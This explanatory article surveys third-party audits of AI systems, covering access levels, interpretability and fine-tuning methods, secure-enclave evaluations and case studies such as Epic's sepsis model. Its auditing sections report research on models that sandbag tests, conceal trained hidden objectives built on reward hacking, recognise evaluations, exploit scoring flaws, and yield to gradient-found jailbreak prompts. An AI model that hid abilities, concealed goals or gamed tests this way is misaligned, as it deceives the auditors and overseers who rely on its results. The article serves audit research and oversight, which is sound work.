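# Third-party audits of AI systems with internal access: scope, independence and funding

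## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside body that neither builds nor buys the system checks, against stated criteria, whether the system or its developer is as safe, fair or compliant as claimed. Outsiders have examined ordinary decision-making software, such as hiring tools and facial recognition, for years, but calls to audit the most capable general-purpose models and their developers are more recent.

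Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, and tells employers that the scores are fair to men and women. An employer who wants to check that claim can see only its own applicants' scores, not the data the software was trained on or how candidates fared elsewhere. A rejected applicant sees even less. The vendor could check, but it also wants to sell the product. An outsider could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. With the vendor's cooperation, the outsider could also examine the training data and find out whether recruiters ever look at applicants the software ranks low.

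The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, says audits are needed because developers know more about a system than the organisations that deploy it, and those organisations know more than their customers or the regulator. An auditor with specialist knowledge examines the system on behalf of everyone else and reports what matters.

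### The parts of an audit

An audit needs an auditor, a company to audit, and criteria, which are the rules or claims that the system has to meet. In the hiring case, a criterion might be that the share of women who pass the first screen must come within a stated margin of the share of men. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria, reaches a conclusion and writes a report. Most readers of the report (employers, regulators, insurers, applicants) could not repeat the work, so the report has to give them enough information to judge how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the report state the scope of the audit, the reasoning behind the conclusion, the conditions under which the conclusion holds and what the company should fix. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

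The criteria are the part of an audit most often missing. In 2022, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found few specific rules for auditing algorithms outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation. It concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. The position had not changed much for the most capable models by September 2026, when Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit.

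Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company claims and also to judge its systems and practices against the law, its published policies and industry best practice. They want both because holding a company only to its own promises works badly if those promises are empty. A company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release would pass.

### Who does the checking

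Companies can audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a unit that reports directly to the board, so it does not answer only to the managers whose work it reviews. Such units are standard at listed companies and banks, and in principle they can see everything. But their staff still depend on the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google dismissed its own AI ethics researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans.

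A company can also hire an outsider. HireVue, which makes hiring software, had the consulting firm ORCAA audit its product. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as an example of what can go wrong when the client controls publication: the consultant may do honest work and the client may still decide what the public hears about it. They also point out that people use "third party" loosely here. A hired consultant is a third party in the sense of being a separate firm, yet many would not call the work external oversight, because the audited company pays for it. (A buyer who checks a product before signing a contract, as a police force might check a facial recognition tool, is by convention a second party.)

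Some audits take place without the company's agreement. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* created 100 automated accounts, used them to watch TikTok videos and recorded what the app recommended. Regulators can go further than journalists, since the law often lets them demand data and code. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago and found that its rankings favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum counts uninvited investigations by journalists and academics as audits, but Raji and colleagues note that by convention they don't count. The label matters little if the investigators state their criteria and publish a documented conclusion. Uninvited auditors are free to write anything, but they usually see only what an ordinary user sees.

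### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation tests what a model or system does, for example whether it can write working attack code or how often it gives false medical advice. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but a test result alone is not an audit. People outside the field often confuse the two.

Some observers mistook METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, for an auditor after its staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by May 2024, METR replied that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and called the tests informal pilots and research collaborations. It explained that its staff had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and that nobody had formally agreed that the findings would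 inform the decision to release. It also said the testers had too little access for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. With GPT-4, they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and never saw the final version that OpenAI released.

METR had evidence but lacked nearly everything else on the list: a report outsiders could read, a conclusion they could rely on, and a settled role in the company's decision, none of which better tests would have provided.

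METR still avoids the word "audit" and describes its current work with developers as evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments. But Brundage and colleagues count METR's later review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, in which METR examined the company's written safety claims, among the first audits at the lowest of their levels. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses a broader term, "third-party AI assessment", for audits, evaluations and verification. This term avoids the dispute and is convenient for surveying policy proposals, but it blurs the distinction that METR took care to draw.

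### Model, system or organisation

An auditor can examine the model, the deployed system around it, or the whole organisation.

A model audit examines the trained program itself. It gives the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but its findings become outdated quickly because people keep inventing new ways past a model's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues add that such an audit is expensive, needs scarce specialists and offers no protection against theft of the model. A system audit covers the model together with the filters, access controls, logs, monitoring and human procedures that surround it in use. For the hiring tool, the auditor examines both the scores and how recruiters use them. An organisational audit covers who may approve a release, who can stop one, and whether staff follow the written rules. Its findings stay valid longest and cost least to obtain, but confirming that a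 company follows its release rule does not show that the tests behind the rule would detect problems.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They contrast this with aviation, where auditors test for a fault at the level where it would occur, so they test components together to find failures between them. One contributing failure in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, was that the company updated and deployed control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft.

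Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as if it were the whole, so that an auditor's conclusions are correct for what was examined but wrong for the company. They describe several ways this can happen. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may examine the public one while a riskier version runs internally with wider permissions. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit, which changes the risk even though the model is the same. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored model files poorly, so a thief can run the stolen model without any of the safeguards the auditor reported on.

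One proposal is to make the company the main unit of audit, covering its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware is included because records of computer use can reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed. The argument for this wider scope is strong, but it requires the auditor to see far more of the company.

### Access and the four assurance levels

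Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define several types of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and run computations on the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity, and can fine-tune the model. Many levels of gray-box access fall between these two. For instance, an auditor might see the probabilities behind each output but not the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, documents and the results of the company's own tests.

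Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. To show this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of "frontier" developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, had just founded a nonprofit called AVERI to press for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

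| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | Confidence that results | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly black-box access to several versions of one system; a small amount of internal information | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problem in that system, provided that the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and samples of logs; interviews across departments | Months at least | Carelessness, or a gap between policy and practice, would probably show in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
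| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; any process or person | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Even deliberate, well-funded deception would come to light | Several million dollars a year |

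The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says, and can report, for example, that three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second system that nobody mentioned. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, confirms that the model under audit is the one that customers get, and checks whether staff followed the release rule. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying.

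At AAL-3, auditors no longer make that assumption. They watch training runs and releases as they happen, and use the computing records to rule out a hidden run above an agreed size. To deceive them, a company would have to corrupt the monitoring itself or collude with others. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is for cases where the reader of the report assumes that the company will cheat if it can, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

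In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as an immediate minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the leading edge. They judged AAL-1 achievable right away and AAL-2 feasible by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy spending on the necessary tools began soon.

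The scheme is a proposal, and its authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. They concede that some other professions would not call work at AAL-1 an audit. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them expertise and a stake in the demand for this work. The most useful part of the scheme may be a column that companies would rather leave out, which states plainly what an audit at each level cannot detect.

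### The distance from present practice

Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, reported that nobody yet performed the kind of audit they had in mind. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any member of the public, and only a few had earlier or greater access. Evaluators mainly tested models for dangerous abilities and paid less attention to safety culture or to how the company managed risk. They tested once, although companies kept updating their systems. They worked under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

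Chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting embedded assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines these as assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Three US states have laid the foundation for outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Independent assessments are also part of a White House accord, which Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) covers.

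Whether such arrangements produce reliable audits depends on scope, access, independence and funding. Too narrow a scope can make an audit ineffective. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it seems to be drawn too narrowly to change much of what employers do, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. Access has to be usable as well as broad. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need people to question. An independent auditor can choose the methods, reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it without reprisal. Researchers who probe models now risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

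Funding affects an auditor's independence because whoever pays can usually decline to hire the same auditor again. Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay for their own audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, with rules on disclosure. At AAL-2, they would also require that auditors not depend on too few clients. They say that from AAL-3 upward, the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

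## What can auditors find from inside a system that they cannot find from outside?

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access, listing the main methods for testing AI systems and the access each one requires. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked almost entirely by querying them. Casper and colleagues argued that querying can reveal a fault but rarely gives much confidence that there is none. Researchers have since tested the value of deeper access by planting faults in models and counting how often auditors find them. So far, the evidence that deeper access helps auditors is fairly good for fine-tuning and access to training data, but much weaker for tools that read a model's internal activity.

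### Queries and output probabilities

*Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares testing with queries alone to crash-testing a car. The auditor doesn't need to understand the engine, and the result applies to the product that people will use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on similar grounds that every audit should have at least black-box access.

An auditor testing a system from outside can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so a failure with an unusual trigger will probably stay hidden. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

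Access to a model's output probabilities is a limited form of internal access. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates, each with a probability. An auditor who sees only the chosen words has to ask the same question many times to learn how often the model answers it badly. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the probabilities make most of this repetition unnecessary. They also let the auditor check whether answers the model gives a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. Companies hesitate to reveal the probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

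### Gradients and internal activations

A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would push the model towards a particular output. To find out whether anything could make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for something else, an auditor computes the gradient, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the mistake more likely, and repeats until the classifier fails or the search stalls. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the usual methods use gradients to shortlist word swaps and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

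Outsiders can sometimes use this method too. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box attacks.

An auditor with white-box access can also alter the model's internal activations directly to see whether it would misbehave in a given internal state, before anyone has found a prompt that produces that state. In 2024 the evidence that this works came mostly from image models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) extended the evidence to language models by finding that the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back. Tampering can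 therefore help an auditor anticipate failures on prompts that nobody has tried.

Auditors can read activations as well as change them. One common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor without internal access can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with access can train a probe to tell whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no probe can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them.

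*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

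Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised a test in 16% of cases in one safety evaluation, although Claude never mentioned this in its answers. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. This matters to an auditor because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in use. But the descriptions are sometimes wrong (one referred to a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text), so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. They were also studying their own company's models, with all the access they wanted.

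### Fine-tuning

Auditors with internal access can find knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often remains, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a little further training brought it back. An auditor can check for such knowledge by training the model on a few correct answers to the kind of task in question and then repeating the test. More simply, the company can lend the auditor a version without the safety training. Bucknall and colleagues note that comparing the two versions would also show how much the safeguards contribute.

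*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning on a harder problem, models that hide their abilities during tests. One team, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two were built to underperform on some tests. The other three were honest, though some had distracting habits such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team had to identify which were which. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, and judged one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it was confident enough to deploy was hiding its abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it judged two out of five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

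That score understates how well the method works, because the team ran out of time to try it everywhere during the game. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The main problem was that the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Auditors don't need that proof if they only want to know how dangerous a model could become, but fine-tuning gives them only a clue about whether it deceives its testers. The game involved ten models, counting a trial round, and one team of auditors, which is too few to calculate reliable error rates.

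*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way for auditors to expose a model's hidden behaviour by fine-tuning it, without knowing what triggers the behaviour. However, they need examples of the suspected behaviour, and the method's error rates are unknown.

### Training data, logs and documents

An auditor can't determine from training data alone whether a hiring tool discriminates. Cen and colleagues point out that the same data can produce a fair model or an unfair one, depending on how the developer uses it. Training data is more useful for explaining behavior an auditor has already seen. For example, many people were impressed that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, but Bucknall and colleagues observe that this looks less impressive given that the training data may have included many TikZ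 drawings of animals. Auditors of widely used training sets have also found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

Documents mostly help an auditor decide where to look. If a company's test results show that it checked for cyberattacks but barely looked at medical advice, the auditor can start with medical advice. Records of who rated the model's answers during training may suggest which biases to test for. The company's code also saves time, because an auditor without it could need weeks or months to find the right settings for fine-tuning a large model.

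Logs record what a system did for real users. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project at the French video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers used records that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it, and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Test accounts could have shown only what the algorithm recommends to those accounts, not what it recommended to real users.

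### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) is the best-known test of whether auditors can find a goal deliberately trained into a model. The researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 an objective built around reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure, and then trained the model to conceal it. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors had to find the single objective behind these habits.

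*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it. This is encouraging, but the game included no honest models, so it could not show how often the teams would have accused an innocent one. The result also depended on the training data. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools that worked on this model did so by helping auditors trace its odd habits back to the data that caused them. With a real model, that data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

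People know the answer after playing such a game once, so later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that an agent with natural language autoencoders found the same hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. When the agent didn't have the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

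### Do white-box tools still help?

In a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many varied openings of plain text for the target model to continue.

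White-box tools did worse than black-box tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone, partly because it chased false leads. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features helped the agent detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, compared with 15 for two black-box tools. The best black-box tools let the agent write the start of the model's answer or feed the model text outside the usual chat format. An ordinary chat window allows neither, so even these tools may need the developer's cooperation.

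One reason for such results is that an auditor may already know what the tool reveals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put this in mathematical form. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then the most that W can add to the auditor's best possible accuracy is

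√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking, the gain is zero.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule, for example whether to buy a car with certain features. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that used gradients improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other white-box tools did not reliably help.

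Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. With neutral names, it made the mistake once in 30. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, natural language autoencoders among them, did not improve its predictions. (A real auditor could simply make the edit and look, which takes only queries.)

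These tools may still prove useful. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a fault can damage a model's general abilities, and that one common white-box tool worked better on models with less damage. Some experiments may therefore underrate the tools, though others may overrate them because narrow training can leave traces that a natural fault would not. Most of the auditors were also AI agents with small budgets, and skilled people with several weeks might get more out of the same tools. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that current tools of this kind have not given auditing agents clear gains. For now, fine-tuning, gradients and the company's records are better reasons to give auditors internal access.

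### Objections to deeper access

Companies worry most about theft of the weights, because training a leading model costs at least tens of millions of dollars and anyone who copies the weights gets the result for nothing. But auditors can have white-box access without receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors send programs to run on the model and get back the results, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Know-how could still leak to competitors, but Casper and colleagues suggest that the company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire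 them.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because auditors can't forget what they have read. Cen and colleagues think that details of the training procedure reveal the most. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For material that no outsider may see, an AI system could write a summary, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

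Audits with deeper access also cost more, because they require specialists and some of the tools are expensive to run. For example, a natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it describes, so auditors cannot use it to check long transcripts in full.

I think whether auditors need internal access depends on what they are trying to find out. Cen and colleagues think that querying a system from outside is enough in many cases. Google went further in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

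Auditors can learn whether a hiring tool passes women at the same rate as men by querying it enough times, because the question is about averages. They may need the training data to explain why the tool ranks women lower. Queries alone can't settle whether a model could help with a cyberattack if someone found the right prompt or retrained stolen weights, because that question is about the worst case. Brundage and colleagues likewise want access to match the audit's scope and AI Assurance Level.

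Readers seldom learn what access the auditor had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 0 to 2 for how fully they described the evaluators' access and resources, and the average was 0.35.

### Testing a model without handing it over

The Dailymotion researchers never saw the company's real data. They wrote their code using mock data from Dailymotion and explained what the code was for. The company then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The software came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for this kind of remote analysis.

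The weakness of this arrangement is that the company sees the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues found the same flaw in many proposals for secure audits, which protect the company's secrets but not the auditor's. A company that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and some questions, such as those about biological weapons, may be too dangerous to share.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also carries a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anthropic and the UK institute tried the method in 2024 with public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and a published set of biology questions. In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported the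 first such test of a leading company's private model on private questions. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The auditor prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
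4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the parts it can't read, a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
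7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or both, they chose beforehand.

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage founded, supplied questions no model had ever processed, taken from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and the main bottlenecks are legal agreements and code review.

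The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too long, so AVERI accepted that nobody could inspect or check all of it, although step 6 requires this. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. The method also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against the user. In the pilot the cloud provider was Google, the company under test, so an auditor who suspected it of cheating would want to run the test on another company's computers.

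The pilot was also a black-box test. It kept the questions secret, but AVERI could only send them and read the answers. A fingerprint of the software also doesn't prove that the weights inside the enclave are the ones customers get, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that companies have a motive to swap in a better-behaved version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could prove a test ran on the right model without revealing its details.

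## How do auditors test a system on data its developer did not choose?

In the Gemini pilot, the auditor supplied the questions, but more often the developer supplies both the system and the test results meant to show that it works. Those results can mislead even when nobody cheats, so auditors try to use alternative data, which is test data they have chosen, collected or generated themselves.

Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool reports that its scores match recruiters' decisions 90% of the time. If some applicants in the test also appeared in the training data, a problem called leakage, the tool may have memorised them, and an employer can learn little from the 90% figure about how well it handles new applicants. The vendor may also have tested the tool only on graduates applying to banks and then sold it to warehouses. Even a fresh sample from the right industry won't help if the test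 measures the wrong thing. Recruiters' decisions are easy to record, but employers want people who will do the job well, and a tool that copies those decisions also picks up the recruiters' prejudices.

Leakage is a particular problem for language models because they train on so much public text. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, and warns that a model with a web browser can look up answers during the test. Even new tasks don't guarantee a sound score. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

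### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems, sells a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Epic built and validated the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

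In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 38,000 patient stays at their own hospital. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

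Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong given those definitions. But a hospital buys such a model to catch cases that its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's test did not measure that. The Michigan team therefore needed a different definition as well as different patients, and it excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

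Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depends on which scores count. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the model's accuracy in three ways:

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
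| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than chance by the last measure. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could mean that a doctor had already begun treatment. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the inputs. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since a patient's record also contains less information early in a hospital stay.

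Epic released a new model in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun developing the model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with the current international one.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model has done much better in outside tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Epic's own figure for the new model was 0.83 to 0.86, which this time roughly matched the outside results.

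False alarms are still common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own past patients before using it, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the old one.

Testing at one new site is not enough to judge a system in general. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An auditor who tested the model only at a hospital with healthier patients might have approved it.

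### Predicting cost in place of illness

Sometimes the developer's data is fine and the auditor only needs to compare the system's scores with something else. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for a commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they worked with, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider extra care for patients above the 55th.

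The researchers had the scores, the algorithm's inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found little bias against Black patients.

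The researchers then compared the same scores with how ill patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients received less care. With the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The algorithm was biased even though it did not use race as an input.

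Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation that replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained algorithm might not achieve the same result, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which no algorithm could have known in advance. When the researchers trained their own algorithms and changed only the target variable, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the target was cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions.

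Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% the researchers would have expected if doctors had relied only on the score.

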